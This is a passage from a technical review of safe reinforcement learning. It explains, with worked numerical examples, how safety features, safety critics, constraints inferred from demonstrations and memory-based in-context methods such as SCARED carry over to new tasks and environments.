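A classifier then learns to predict the label from the state. Its output is a list of probabilities, one for each label, and its loss on a state is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the label that the program recorded. Suppose the agent passed through s₄ in three other episodes, in which it entered the lava one move later, never, and never. The four labels are then 3, 1, 5 and 5, and the prediction with the lowest average loss matches their frequencies:

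(0.25, 0, 0.25, 0, 0.5).

The classifier's average loss is 1.04, compared with 1.61 for one that gives each of the five labels a probability of 0.2. SRPL appends the classifier's five probabilities to the state, and the policy learns how to use them. The main navigation experiments used an 80-step horizon divided into groups of four steps, so SRPL appended 20 numbers.

The feature reflects the agent's past behaviour as well as the layout. If the agent has always walked carefully past the lava, the cells beside the lava get high labels. Mani and colleagues therefore train the classifier on data from many recent policies and discard the oldest data, so that the labels stay relevant to how the agent behaves now. This worked better than using only data from the current policy. Giving CPO the current policy's expected risk as a single number did not improve its results, probably because CPO already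 estimates future cost.

### Results with and without the feature

Mani and colleagues added the feature to several constrained algorithms. The table shows the results for PointGoal1 with a budget of 10 per episode. In this task, a simulated robot must reach a goal without crossing marked hazards. The cost rate is the number of unsafe steps per hundred over all of training. The percentage changes are calculated from the means.

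| Algorithm | Return without feature | Return with feature | Change | Cost rate without feature | Cost rate with feature | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 6.25 | 11.63 | +86% | 1.61 | 1.49 | −7.5% |
| CRPO | 7.49 | 10.49 | +40% | 1.58 | 1.51 | −4.4% |
| TRPO-PID | 2.96 | 7.31 | +147% | 1.09 | 1.07 | −1.8% |
| SauteRL | 3.63 | 4.46 | +23% | 1.08 | 1.05 | −2.8% |

(TRPO-PID is a PID Lagrangian method, and SauteRL gives the policy its remaining budget as an input.)

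The feature raised reward much more than it reduced cost. The 19.67% fall in cost rate that the paper lists for CPO is a fall only in the part of the rate above 1.0. If episodes last the suite's usual 1,000 steps, a rate of 1.0 exactly uses up the budget. On this measure, all eight versions were over budget on average during training, but that average includes their early mistakes and does not show whether the final policies complied.

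The feature reduced accidents more in other tasks. When a simulated hand had to turn a pen, it cut drops during CPO's training by 28%, from 6,667 to 4,797. In simulated traffic, it cut CPO's total training cost by 26% and raised the success rate from 9% to 47%. The feature also helped more when the robot in PointGoal1 had to work from camera images, raising CPO's return from 2.54 to 8.13 and cutting its cost rate by 15%, from 2.0 to 1.7. Each result averages five training runs, and the returns varied widely between runs.

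### From pressing buttons to reaching a goal

Mani and colleagues tested whether the feature carries over to a new task by training it on PointButton1 and using it on PointGoal1. In PointButton1, the robot has to press buttons in the right order, and it incurs cost for pressing a wrong button or touching hazards or moving obstacles. They changed the sensors so that observations in both tasks had the same form, giving the distance to the nearest object in each direction and its type.

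In one set of runs, the policy started from scratch on PointGoal1 and only the classifier carried over. With the classifier frozen, the agent learned faster than plain CPO and met the budget sooner, but it performed worse in the end than an agent whose classifier had trained on PointGoal1 from the start. Mani and colleagues attribute this to the different hazards in the two tasks. When they let the transferred classifier keep learning, the agent matched the final performance of the agent whose classifier had trained on PointGoal1 from the start, and met the budget sooner.

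They also transferred the policy together with the classifier. A frozen classifier again made learning faster than transferring a CPO policy alone, and fine-tuning the classifier improved both learning speed and compliance with the cost budget. The frozen classifier also sped up learning when they changed the budget on PointGoal1, which makes sense because distance to a hazard does not depend on the budget.

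In the setting the paper calls "zeroshot", only the classifier was frozen. The policy trained on PointGoal1 in every case and incurred cost during training. The experiment therefore measures whether the classifier makes learning a related task safer and faster. It does not test whether an agent would avoid hazards in an unseen environment without practice, which would require freezing the policy too and counting its costs from the first episode.

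A frozen classifier could do poorly in such a test if the dynamics changed. On a newly slippery floor, it would give the same distances as before, even though a cell that used to be three moves from an accident may now be one slip away. Recoloured lava could also mislead the classifier, because the classifier learns from the same observations as the policy.

### A safety critic that filters actions on a new task

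A safety critic evaluates actions as well as states, so it can reject a dangerous action before the agent takes it. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, trained one in an environment where failures were tolerable, then used it to restrict the agent while it learned a harder task. Their critic satisfies

Q_safe(s, a) = 1 if s is unsafe, and γ · E[Q_safe(s′, a′)] otherwise,

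where s′ and a′ are the next state and action. With γ close to 1, this is roughly the probability of ever failing.

To choose an action, the agent samples several from the policy and discards those with Q_safe above a threshold ε. It then picks from the rest in proportion to the policy's probabilities, or takes the action with the lowest Q_safe if none passes. During learning on the new task, a Lagrange multiplier also pushes the policy towards actions with a critic value of at most ε.

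The critic's estimates depend on what the agent does after the action. If a careful step were always followed by reckless moves in the training data, the careful step would look dangerous too. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore collect the critic's data with the filter on.

They tested the method on three simulated tasks:

- In a navigation task with random disturbances, a direct route to the goal crossed a narrow bridge between two lava pits. The agent fell in about 1% of episodes while it learned.
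- A four-legged robot, the Minitaur, trained to walk at 0.3 metres per second and then had to learn to walk at 0.4. It fell about 5% of the time, roughly a third as often as with the same learning algorithm and no critic.
- A robot hand that had learned to give a cube a quarter turn had to turn it an eighth further. It dropped the cube less often than with any other method, but the version without a critic performed the task better.

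One variant of the walking task raised the friction of the robot's feet by 25%, and the method reportedly still worked. Of these changes, only the one in friction alters the dynamics. The failure rates cover the whole period of learning on the new task, so they do not isolate the first episode, but the filter is active from the first step. Some run-time shields apply a similar filter to a policy that has finished training.

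The threshold changed the agent's behaviour as intended. In the navigation task, an agent with ε = 0.05 took the long way round the lava, while one with ε = 0.2 took the riskier route over the bridge.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that the discounted probability of failure stays below ε throughout learning, but the proof assumes that the critic is perfectly accurate and that its training data cover every state and action the agent meets in the new task. An unseen environment is likely to break the second assumption, because the critic has no data on its unfamiliar states. The critic also estimates risk under the old dynamics, so even one that was perfect for those dynamics could be wrong after a change in friction. The researchers list unfamiliar inputs to the critic as an open problem.

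### Cautious planning after varied training

*Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (Zhang, Cheung et al., 2020) introduced *Cautious Adaptation in RL* (CARL), which combines a record of past catastrophes with training in many environments. CARL trains an ensemble of networks to predict the next state and whether a catastrophe will occur. A property such as the width of a car varies between training episodes and is not given to the networks, so they have to learn a range of possible outcomes for each action.

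In a new environment, the agent uses these predictions to plan:

1. It generates many sequences of future actions.
2. The ensemble simulates each sequence and predicts its reward R(A).
3. At every simulated step, the program counts the share of networks that put the chance of a catastrophe above 50%. The sum of these shares is g(A).
4. The agent selects the sequence with the highest R(A) − λg(A), takes its first action and plans again from the new state.

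Zhang and colleagues set λ so high that a plan loses 10,000 points each time one of their five networks predicts a catastrophe. For example, if one network predicts a catastrophe at the second step and two do at the third, the plan loses 30,000 points. Rewards in their running task were around 1,400, so the agent in effect minimises predicted catastrophes first and uses reward to choose among equally safe plans. SPiDR's penalty on disagreement, by contrast, applies whether or not the predicted states could be dangerous.

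Most of the test environments lay outside the training range:

| Task | What changed | Training | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | Pole length | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.3 to 2.5 |
| Driving round a corner | Car width | 0.05 to 0.1 | 0.075 to 0.2 |
| Rolling two balls in a robot hand | Ball size | 0.026 to 0.027 | 0.0255 to 0.029 |
| Running on two legs | Disabled joint | Other joints | Front foot |

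The most informative comparison is with an agent that had the same kind of model and training environments but planned for reward alone. When the car was twice as wide as any in training, only CARL completed the turn, because it slowed down and swung wide while the reward-only planner clipped the corner. CARL also dropped the balls less often at all six sizes. In the running task, it earned a reward of about 1,400, compared with nearly 1,200 for the reward-only planner, and had the fewest catastrophes of all the methods.

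With poles of length 1.5 or more, far outside the training range, nearly every method failed in almost every episode, and CARL's caution only delayed the fall. Within the training range, CARL earned slightly less reward than the reward-only planner on the pole and driving tasks.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a version without catastrophe labels, which judged each plan by the worse half of its predicted rewards. It earned a reward of only about 750 in the running task and dropped the balls more often than the reward-only planner. The labels therefore seem to matter, and pessimism about reward did not replace them.

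More caution did not always reduce accidents. Lowering the threshold at which a network's prediction counts as a catastrophe from 50% to 25% often stopped the car from turning, and it then drifted into other road edges that it had not encountered in training.

CARL continues to update its model in the new environment, for ten episodes in most tasks, so most of these results show adaptation. On the pole, driving and ball tasks, however, it earned more reward than the reward-only planner from the first episode. These first episodes are the closest the experiments come to a zero-shot test, although the early advantage is in reward.

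### When knowledge of old costs still applies

In *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023) prove that a policy that is safe in one task is also safe in another if the available actions are the same, the new budget is at least as large as the old one, and each new state can be matched to an old one so that future costs do not change. Moving the goal meets this last condition because goals incur no cost, but making the floor slippery does not.

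Even under these conditions, agents may not stay safe during further training. Yang and colleagues pre-trained agents to explore safely in simulated navigation tasks, then gave them a goal. The agents exceeded the safety limit while learning to reach the goal. An agent stayed within the limit throughout when a separate, fixed guide policy took over after an unsafe step, as in Zubia's method. This is a reason to keep knowledge about danger in a component that training on the new reward cannot overwrite, as Srinivasan and colleagues do with their critic.

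Successor features allow an agent to recalculate the costs of old policies when the task changes. They record how much of each feature a policy will encounter, such as steps in a red zone or on a wet floor, with later steps discounted. Suppose route A involves three steps in the red zone, route B involves two on the wet floor, and discounting is negligible. If only the red zone has a cost, at 1 per step, the routes cost 3 and 0. If a new task adds a cost of 2 per step on the wet floor, they cost 3 and 4, which the agent can calculate without trying either route in the new task. The calculation transfers when the dynamics stay the same and both reward and cost are weighted sums of the recorded features. If the floor becomes slippery, the recorded totals are wrong, and if a new hazard is not among the features, the calculation omits its cost.

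Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-Constrained Policy Transfer with Successor Features*, show that the Lagrange multiplier must be estimated again for each new task. The transferred policy can fall further short of the best policy when this estimate is less accurate or when the new rewards and costs differ more from the old ones. In a grid of four rooms with traps, re-estimating the multiplier led to fewer failures than fixing it at 0 or 1. Their method generally had fewer failures than the other transfer methods on this grid and in two simulated robot tasks, but it works only with a limited set of discrete actions.

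### Hazards beyond the horizon

A distance feature can miss a danger that is already unavoidable. Suppose a drone has flown too far to return on its remaining battery and will crash in 300 steps. With a horizon of 80, SRPL labels its current state 80, the same label it gives a state that never leads to a crash. Mani and colleagues acknowledge this problem, giving the example of a long one-way track that ends in an unsafe state. They consider such cases unusual for robots, but any machine that can run out of fuel or braking distance may face one.

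The discount in a safety critic has a similar effect. Srinivasan and colleagues used γ = 0.7 and ε = 0.1 by default. An action that is certain to cause a failure six steps later scores 0.7⁶ ≈ 0.12, and the filter rejects it. If the failure comes seven steps later, the score is about 0.08 and the action passes. CARL's planning horizon was 8 to 25 steps, depending on the task.

Extending the horizon also has drawbacks. For intrinsic fear, Lipton and colleagues prove that an accurate fear network lowers the average reward per step by at most λε, where ε here is the probability that the best policy is in a state marked as dangerous. A larger k marks more states as dangerous, including some that the best policy needs to visit, which raises ε and weakens the guarantee. In simulated traffic, Mani and colleagues found little benefit from extending SRPL's horizon beyond about 50 steps.

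Labels from long before an accident also transfer less well. A label from 200 steps before the agent enters lava depends mostly on what the agent chose to do in between, and an agent with a new goal will choose differently. A label from one step before depends mostly on the position of the lava and the next move.

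## Constraints inferred from demonstrations

The methods described so far need a written cost function, or at least accidents that a program can label. Many everyday requirements have neither. A household robot should not break plates, whatever task it is doing, but few owners could list every such rule. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning infers the constraint from demonstrations by experts who already respect it. In most versions, the program is given the reward the expert was pursuing, so if the expert passed up a more rewarding course of action, a constraint probably ruled it out.

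### An expert who never enters a room

Suppose an expert carries parcels from the entrance of a building to an office and loses one point of reward for every step. The direct route takes 5 steps, and a detour through the storeroom would take 12. The expert never enters the storeroom, perhaps because it is dangerous, or perhaps because there is no reason to go there. A second task can help show which explanation is right. The workshop is 4 steps from the entrance through the storeroom and 10 steps along a corridor. If the expert takes the corridor to the workshop, they give up six points to avoid something about the storeroom.

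*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) introduced a method that selects the constraints under which the demonstrations are most likely. Assume the expert chooses a route with probability proportional to e raised to its total reward. If the storeroom is allowed, the expert takes the direct route to the office with probability 1/(1 + e⁻⁷) ≈ 0.999 and the corridor to the workshop with probability 1/(1 + e⁶) ≈ 0.0025. If the storeroom is forbidden, both probabilities are 1. The office demonstration is therefore almost no evidence of a hazard, while the workshop demonstration is about 400 times as likely if the storeroom is forbidden.

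However, forbidding the storeroom still raises the likelihood of the office demonstration slightly, from 0.999 to 1. Unless something limits the number of constraints, a program that maximises likelihood after seeing only the office task will therefore forbid the storeroom and every other place the expert did not visit. More tasks also help with this problem, because a single safe walk through the storeroom shows that it is allowed.

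The 2019 method worked only in small, discrete environments with known dynamics. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) removed both restrictions.

### Alternating between policies and constraints

In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) treat the problem as a game between two players. One chooses policies that earn as much reward as possible, and the other chooses a cost function that makes those policies look worse than the expert's. In the version for several tasks, each task has its own known reward, while the dynamics and the constraint are the same in all of them:

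1. Start with a candidate cost function c.
2. For each task k, use constrained policy optimisation to find the policy π_k with the highest reward whose cost under c is within a budget of zero.
3. Choose a new c that maximises Σ_k [J_c(π_k) − J_c(expert k)], averaged over the policies from all rounds so far. Consider only cost functions under which every expert stays within budget.
4. Repeat, and keep the cost function that does best on validation data.

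If no constraint applies in the first round, the agent cuts through the storeroom on its way to the workshop. The expert did not, so the new cost function penalises entering the storeroom. In the second round the agent takes the corridor, as the expert did, and there is no difference left to penalise.

In practice, the cost function is a neural network trained to distinguish the agent's states from the experts' states. Step 2 uses a PID Lagrangian method and takes the most computation because it requires a full training run for every task in every round.

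### When the learned constraint is safe on a new task

Kim and colleagues give two conditions under which the result carries over to a task with a new reward. The geometric condition guarantees that the program finds the true constraint. A policy in the 5×5 lava grid can be described by how often it makes each of the four moves in each of the 25 cells, which gives 100 numbers. Its expected cost is a weighted sum of these numbers, so a flat boundary separates the policies within budget from the others. Fixing a flat boundary in 100 dimensions takes 100 independent points, so the program would need 100 optimal experts. Each expert must give up reward because of the constraint, and no expert's behaviour can be a mixture of the others'. An agent that knows the boundary can stay safe whatever its reward, as long as the dynamics do not change.

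Kim and colleagues call these assumptions strong. One requires the experts' behaviour to lie in the interior of the set of possible behaviours, which means that every expert sometimes makes every possible move in every reachable cell. An expert who never enters lava does not meet this requirement, so the assumption is poorly suited to constraints that forbid catastrophes.

The statistical condition is weaker. It assumes that tasks come at random from a fixed distribution and that the true constraint is among the |F| candidates the program considers. For each candidate, the program estimates how much more the agent's policies cost than the experts', averaged over tasks. According to the proof, all these estimates are within ε of the true averages with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of tasks K satisfies

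K ≥ 2T² ln(2|F|/δ) / ε²,

where T is the length of an episode and each step costs between 0 and 1. With 1,000 candidates, 50-step episodes, δ = 0.05 and ε = 5, this comes to about 2,100 tasks. With enough tasks and rounds, the agent's true cost on new tasks is then at most slightly above the experts' on average, and its reward is at most slightly below theirs.

The agent should be safe on average across new tasks that resemble the demonstrated ones, but it may not be safe on a rare task, such as the only one that gives it a reason to enter the boiler room.

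### Recovering a speed limit and the walls of a maze

Kim and colleagues first tested single tasks with a simulated four-legged robot that had to respect either a speed limit or a diagonal boundary. They allowed only linear constraints on the relevant variable. Over ten rounds, the error in the learned speed limit, whose true value was 0.75, fell from 0.249 to 0.006, and the error in the boundary fell from 0.052 to 0.000. Their implementation of an earlier method had errors of 0.246 for the speed limit and 0.311 for the boundary. The final policies earned more reward than the experts in both tasks. Their true cost was also lower in the boundary task, but it was about 22 units higher in the speed task, even though the learned limit was almost exact.

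The multi-task experiment used a maze whose walls the robot could walk through at a cost of 1 per step. The ten tasks had different goals along the right-hand side. A constraint learned from one task contained false walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning a constraint from each task separately and then averaging them or taking their maximum also failed. A single constraint learned from all ten tasks roughly reproduced the real walls, and the agent matched the experts' reward and violations.

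This supports the argument for using several tasks. However, all ten tasks supplied demonstrations and none was held out for testing, so the case for safety on an unseen task depends on the theory and on how closely the learned walls matched the real ones.

### Moving constraints between Goal and Push

In *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees*, Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2023) tested constraints on other tasks. Their method records features of the expert's behaviour, here the robot's speed, acceleration and distance from hazards in 16 directions. A decision tree then encloses the recorded values in boxes, and the program treats anything outside the boxes as a violation. It later deletes rules that a learning agent almost never breaks, on the grounds that breaking a real constraint should bring more reward.

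The researchers used two simulated robots, Point and Car, and two tasks. The tasks were Goal, the navigation task of PointGoal1, and Push, in which the robot must push a box to the target. They transferred only the learned constraint to the new task, where they trained a new policy with PPO-Lagrangian, using the constraint as its cost. The table shows some of the results, averaged over ten runs. The true cost comes from the benchmark's own cost function, which the agent did not see.

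| Constraint learned from | Used for | Reward | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point, Goal | Point, Goal | 13.9 | 27.9 |
| Point, Push | Point, Goal | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Car, Goal | Point, Goal | 12.2 | 41.0 |
| Point, Push | Point, Push | 0.6 | 26.2 |
| Point, Goal | Point, Push | 0.6 | 54.5 |
| Car, Goal | Car, Goal | 15.1 | 33.7 |
| Point, Goal | Car, Goal | 4.9 | 35.1 |

Constraints from Goal were too lenient in Push, where they doubled the true cost without raising the reward. Constraints from Push were too strict in Goal, where they cut the cost by 84% but also cut the robot's reward by 96%.

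The constraints are probably strict because, as with the unvisited storeroom, the tree forbids whatever the experts did not do. The Push experts did poorly even when they trained with the true constraint, so they probably showed a narrow range of behaviour. Deeper trees make this worse because they enclose the demonstrations more tightly. Habits were also mistaken for requirements when Baert and colleagues learned rules from recordings of German motorway traffic. One rule pushed the car into the lane to its left in certain gaps between other vehicles, and they doubt that it describes desirable driving.

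Constraints transferred better between robots than between tasks, but still imperfectly. With the Car robot's constraint, the Point robot kept most of its reward in the Goal task, but its true cost was 47% higher than with its own constraint.

### Constraints that include the expert's braking distance

*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) explains why constraints inferred from demonstrations on one robot may not hold for another with different dynamics. A driver who avoids trees also avoids every state from which hitting a tree is inevitable, such as heading for one at high speed from two metres away. Safe demonstrations contain neither collisions nor these states, so a program learning from them cannot tell the two apart and forbids both. The size of the forbidden region therefore depends on how well the demonstrator's car brakes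 and steers.

Qadri and colleagues confirmed this by running Kim and colleagues' algorithm on about 200 demonstrations from each of two simulated cars, one agile and one sluggish, that had to avoid a round obstacle. For both cars, the learned constraint resembled the region in which a collision was already inevitable, which they had computed separately. This region was larger for the sluggish car.

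They then analysed, without further experiments, what happens when a different car trains under such a constraint:

- A constraint from a very agile car covers little more than the obstacle itself. It suits a sluggish car, which learns its own braking distance in training.
- A constraint from a sluggish car makes an agile one keep further away than it needs to.
- A constraint from a moderately agile car also makes a sluggish one too cautious, because it adds its own braking distance to a region that already includes some.

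The analysis assumes that the new car can satisfy the constraint and that its policy is trained on that car's dynamics. A program that only used the agile car's constraint to block the sluggish car's next move would intervene too late.

### Penalties that stop working

A simpler approach is to infer a penalty and subtract it from the reward. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that this takes fewer samples but transfers less safely. In the building, a penalty of 7 for entering the storeroom explains why the expert gave up six points. If a new task offers a shortcut through the storeroom that saves 20 steps, the agent accepts the penalty and goes in, whereas a constraint with a budget of zero still keeps it out. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the same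 point with a similar example.

Yue and colleagues show that an inferred cost function preserves safety only where the critical regions of the old and new environments overlap. For example, a program that learned to avoid a storeroom in one building has not learned to avoid a hazard in a room that exists only in a new building.

### Tests in new environments

Yue and colleagues describe the transfer of constraints to new environments as largely unexplored, but a few experiments exist. In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024) infer constraints without knowing each expert's reward. They assume that every cost is a weighted sum of known features. Suppose one safe driver averages 6 seconds of speeding and no tailgating per trip, and another averages no speeding and 4 seconds of tailgating. A policy that averages 3 seconds of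 speeding and 2 of tailgating must also be safe, because each of its costs is halfway between those of the two drivers. Their method permits only policies whose average features are a weighted average of the demonstrators'.

This argument does not involve the dynamics, so it also applies in a new environment, as long as costs depend on the features in the same way and the agent can find a policy there whose totals fall within the safe set. In 10×10 grids, Lindner and colleagues learned constraints where 20% of moves were random and applied them where no moves were random. The resulting policies were safe, while policies copied directly from the experts were not. In a driving simulator, constraints learned among very defensive drivers kept the agent safe among very aggressive ones, and constraints learned from left and right turns kept it safe when it drove straight on. With few demonstrations,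 however, the program often found no policy in the safe set and made the car stand still before the junction. Combining safety with high reward took about 200 demonstrations.

Some constraints concern the order of events. In *ILCL*, Cho, Jang and Park (2025) keep the structure of Kim and colleagues' game but search for logical formulas, such as "avoid blue regions until you have reached a green one". They tested the formulas in new environments with rearranged regions, wavy surfaces to wipe, or a peg hole tilted by 45° or 90° instead of at most 10°, and trained a new policy in each environment. All five comparison methods, including Kim and colleagues', broke the true constraint in more than 85.9% of episodes, with one exception. This was a method on the wiping task that often got stuck at the start. Most of the comparison methods judge one state at a time and cannot express an order of events,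 which puts them at a disadvantage in these tests.

ILCL had the lowest violation rate in every new environment, but its rate on the peg task was still 63.3%. Many of the violations occurred because the policies did not always obey the learned formula. When Cho and colleagues took example formulas from each task and counted only the episodes that obeyed them, an average of 7.8% of those episodes broke the true constraint. A new policy can therefore violate even a correct constraint if the Lagrangian method used to train it treats the constraint as a soft limit. A real robot arm also inserted pegs into holes at three new angles, after four hours of practice for each angle.

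### Which demonstrations to collect

Several recent methods infer constraints from less data. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) uses only safe demonstrations. Its method learns a model of the dynamics, varies the expert's actions in that model and searches for variations that would earn more reward. If the expert was optimal, any such variation must break the constraint, so it can serve as an example of unsafe behaviour without anyone carrying it out. In four mazes, the overlap between the learned and true unsafe regions averaged 0.71, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.43 for the main earlier method, which also used potentially unsafe data. The researchers tested the agents in the same mazes that supplied the demonstrations, so the results do not show whether the constraints transfer.

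Other methods choose which demonstrations to request. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025) picks start and goal positions for which the expert's route should reveal the most about the unknown constraint. The constraints learned this way were more accurate than those learned from random positions, in simulation and on hardware.

Transferring a constraint to new dynamics may require demonstrations from different machines. Qadri and colleagues suggest learning one constraint per system and forbidding only the states that all of them forbid. The combined constraint would then omit a braking margin that only a sluggish car needs, leaving something close to the obstacle itself. They have not tested this, but a parallel result exists for rewards. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut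 and colleagues (2026) choose the dynamics under which the expert should demonstrate next, and prove that the inferred reward then transfers to any dynamics. The number of demonstrations their guarantee requires does not grow with the number of dynamics available to choose from.

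## Memory of what has happened in the current environment

Demonstrations can teach an agent what kinds of hazard to avoid, but not where they are in a building that no demonstrator has entered. An agent that faces invisible lava or a possibly slippery floor therefore has to remember the results of its own moves. Its record of states, actions, rewards and costs so far in the current environment is called the context. A policy that takes the context as an input can behave differently in two buildings that look identical, even though its weights are fixed.

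### Guessing again after a wrong guess

Memory can help even when the agent sees the whole state. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this with a guessing game in which the agent names the piece of clothing in a picture. It loses one point for each wrong answer and guesses again at the same picture, up to 20 times, until it is right. The researchers trained a DQN agent on 10,000 pictures. When its first guess at a new picture was wrong, it repeated that guess until the episode ended, because the picture, and therefore the action with the highest Q-value, had not changed. An agent that worked through the labels from the most to the least likely did equally well in training and better on new pictures.

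Suppose a network gives an 80% chance that a picture shows a shirt and a 20% chance that it shows a coat. Always answering "shirt" gives 0.2 × 20 = 4 wrong answers on average, while answering "shirt" and switching to "coat" if that is wrong gives 0.2. The best an agent without memory can do is choose at random with probabilities proportional to the square roots of 0.8 and 0.2, so that it answers "shirt" two times in three. This gives 0.8 wrong answers on average.

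Ghosh and colleagues describe the general problem as an epistemic POMDP. A POMDP is a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent does not see everything that determines what happens next. Here the hidden part is which of the possible environments it is in. Let D be the training data and P(M | D) the probability of each environment M given those data. Each episode draws one M from this distribution and keeps it until the end, and the agent sees the state but not M. The value of a policy is

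J(π) = E_(M ~ P(M | D)) [J_r(π, M)].

If the probabilities are right, this equals the agent's expected reward at test time. The same holds for cost, which is also an average over the possible environments.

A policy can therefore be best in 99% of the possible environments and still be a bad choice. If an action gives a reward of 1 in those environments and −200 in the remaining 1%, its average reward is −1.01, and an agent that takes it only half the time loses half as much on average. The best policy without memory may also avoid every action that is best in some environment. Suppose action A gives 1 in one environment and −2 in another, action B does the reverse, and waiting gives 0. If both environments are equally likely, A and B each average −0.5, so an agent without memory should wait. An agent with memory can try A once, see the reward and then take the right action every time. Its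 expected total reward over ten steps is −0.5 + 9 = 8.5.

### Two doors and ten episodes

The same reasoning applies to safety. Suppose a delivery robot has to pass through one of two doors in every episode and stays in the same building for ten episodes. In each building, one door hides a hazard with a cost of 1, and it is equally likely to be the left or the right door. A policy that always takes the left door incurs a total cost of 10 in half of the buildings and 0 in the rest, so its expected total cost is 5. Choosing at random in each episode has the same expected total. A policy with memory can start with either door and switch if it incurs a cost. It then incurs the cost at most once, and its expected total is 0.5.

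The policy with memory incurs all of this cost in the first episode. Its average cost over the ten episodes is 0.05, so it meets a budget of 0.1 if the budget applies to the average, but not if it applies to each episode.

If the first hit destroys the robot, memory does not lower the chance of it. A robot with memory dies in half of the buildings, exactly as often as one that always takes the left door. (Choosing at random each time is far worse, with a 99.9% chance of death within ten episodes.)

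The robot would need evidence before the accident. If looking through a window identified the safe door 95% of the time, a robot that looked first would cut its chance of death from 50% to 5%. But ordinary training may not teach it to look. Ghosh and colleagues illustrate this with a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. It can peek through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or follow a hand-drawn map. In the training zoos it can learn to read every map perfectly, so training favours the map. If it then misreads more than 5% of the maps in new zoos, peeking would have been better.

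### An early method with four linked policies

Ghosh and colleagues' own method, LEEP, has no memory. It looks for a policy that reacts only to the current observation but hedges where the agent is unsure:

1. Draw four overlapping sets of levels at random from the training levels.
2. Train one PPO policy on each set.
3. Combine the policies by taking, for each action, the highest probability that any of the four gives it, then rescale these numbers so that they sum to 1.
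4. During training, penalise each policy for differing from the combined one.

LEEP was trained on 200 levels of each of four Procgen games. On new levels, it earned more reward than ordinary PPO in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, and about the same in BigFish. With only 50 training levels of Maze, PPO got worse on new levels as it trained and ended below its random starting policy, while LEEP did not. An ensemble without the penalty in step 4 improved on PPO, but by less than LEEP did. Averaging the four policies worked less well than taking the highest probability.

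These experiments measured only reward, and the rule in step 3 could be dangerous near a hazard. Suppose three policies give a safe move a probability of 0.9 and a fatal one 0.1, while the fourth reverses these probabilities. The combined policy then takes the fatal move with probability 0.5, whereas averaging would reduce this to 0.3 and a majority vote would reject the move. The penalty on disagreement makes such a split less likely but does not rule it out.

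### How SCARED trains an agent to use its history

In-context reinforcement learning trains one network on many environments so that it can later adapt to a new one from its history alone. In *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Moeini, Kwon and colleagues add a cost budget to this setting. Their method, SCARED, uses a transformer, the type of network behind large language models. The transformer's input includes the current state and a context covering the current episode and all earlier ones in the same environment.

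The network also receives the cost-to-go, which starts each episode at the budget d and works like the remaining budget in the constrained decision transformer.

Write R_k and C_k for the total reward and cost in episode k. The aim is to

maximise E[Σ_k R_k] subject to E[C_k] ≤ d for every episode k.

The standard Lagrangian method would use a separate multiplier for each episode. That would fix the number of episodes in advance, and the multipliers for late episodes would get fewer updates whenever a training run was short, which made training unstable. SCARED therefore uses a single multiplier λ and counts only the episodes that exceed the budget:

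L(π, λ) = E[Σ_k R_k] − λ Σ_k max(0, E[C_k] − d).

After each improvement to the policy, the multiplier follows the worst episode:

λ ← max(0, λ + η · max_k (E[C_k] − d)).

Suppose the budget is 10 and three episodes have expected costs of 16, 11 and 4. A plain sum of the differences from the budget would be 6 + 1 − 6 = 1, so the third episode would cancel most of the excess from the other two. SCARED adds only the excesses, which gives 6 + 1 = 7. With η = 0.05, λ rises by 0.05 × 6 = 0.3. If the costs then fall to 9, 8 and 4, λ drops by 0.05. The policy gains nothing from cutting costs in an episode that is already within budget, so it does not become needlessly cautious there.

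Each round of training has four steps:

1. Draw an environment and a budget at random.
2. Run many episodes in that environment, 50 in the grid tasks and 20 in the others, without clearing the context between them.
3. Train one critic to estimate future reward and another to estimate future cost.
4. Adjust the policy towards higher estimated reward and, in episodes that went over budget, towards lower estimated cost as well.

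### What the fixed-point theorem assumes

At a resting point of this procedure, the policy maximises L and the multiplier no longer changes. Moeini and colleagues prove that the policy at any resting point solves the constrained problem, so it is optimal and within budget in every episode. They also prove that every optimal policy is a resting point for some sufficiently large λ.

The theorem assumes that expected reward and cost are bounded and change continuously with the policy, and that some policy meets the budget and earns the most reward possible within it. This last assumption fails in the two-door building if the robot must go through a door and the budget is 0.1 per episode. The theorem also requires a zero duality gap, meaning that replacing the constraints with penalties weighted by suitable multipliers gives the same best reward as enforcing them directly.

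It does not show that training converges, and Moeini and colleagues leave a full proof open. It also does not cover unseen environments, because SCARED, like other constrained methods, estimates cost only in the environments it trains on.

### Hazards that move from the centre to the edge

The first test uses a 9×9 grid with 25 obstacles and a goal. The agent observes only its own position, not the obstacles or the goal. It incurs a cost of 1 whenever it steps on an obstacle and gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, which ends the episode. It starts in the centre and has 50 episodes of up to 30 steps to learn a layout. In training, the chance that an object lands on a cell is proportional to e^(−α · distance from the centre), so most objects are near the start. In testing, the exponent is positive, so most are near the edge. With α = 0.5, the first obstacle is about 4.5 times as likely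 to land next to the start as four cells away in training, and the odds are reversed in testing.

Moeini and colleagues prove that the two distributions separate completely as α grows without limit. At α = 0.5, the formula gives an overlap of about half for a single object such as the goal, so many test goals are in places where goals sometimes appeared in training. But a layout with all 25 obstacles near the edge would be much rarer in training.

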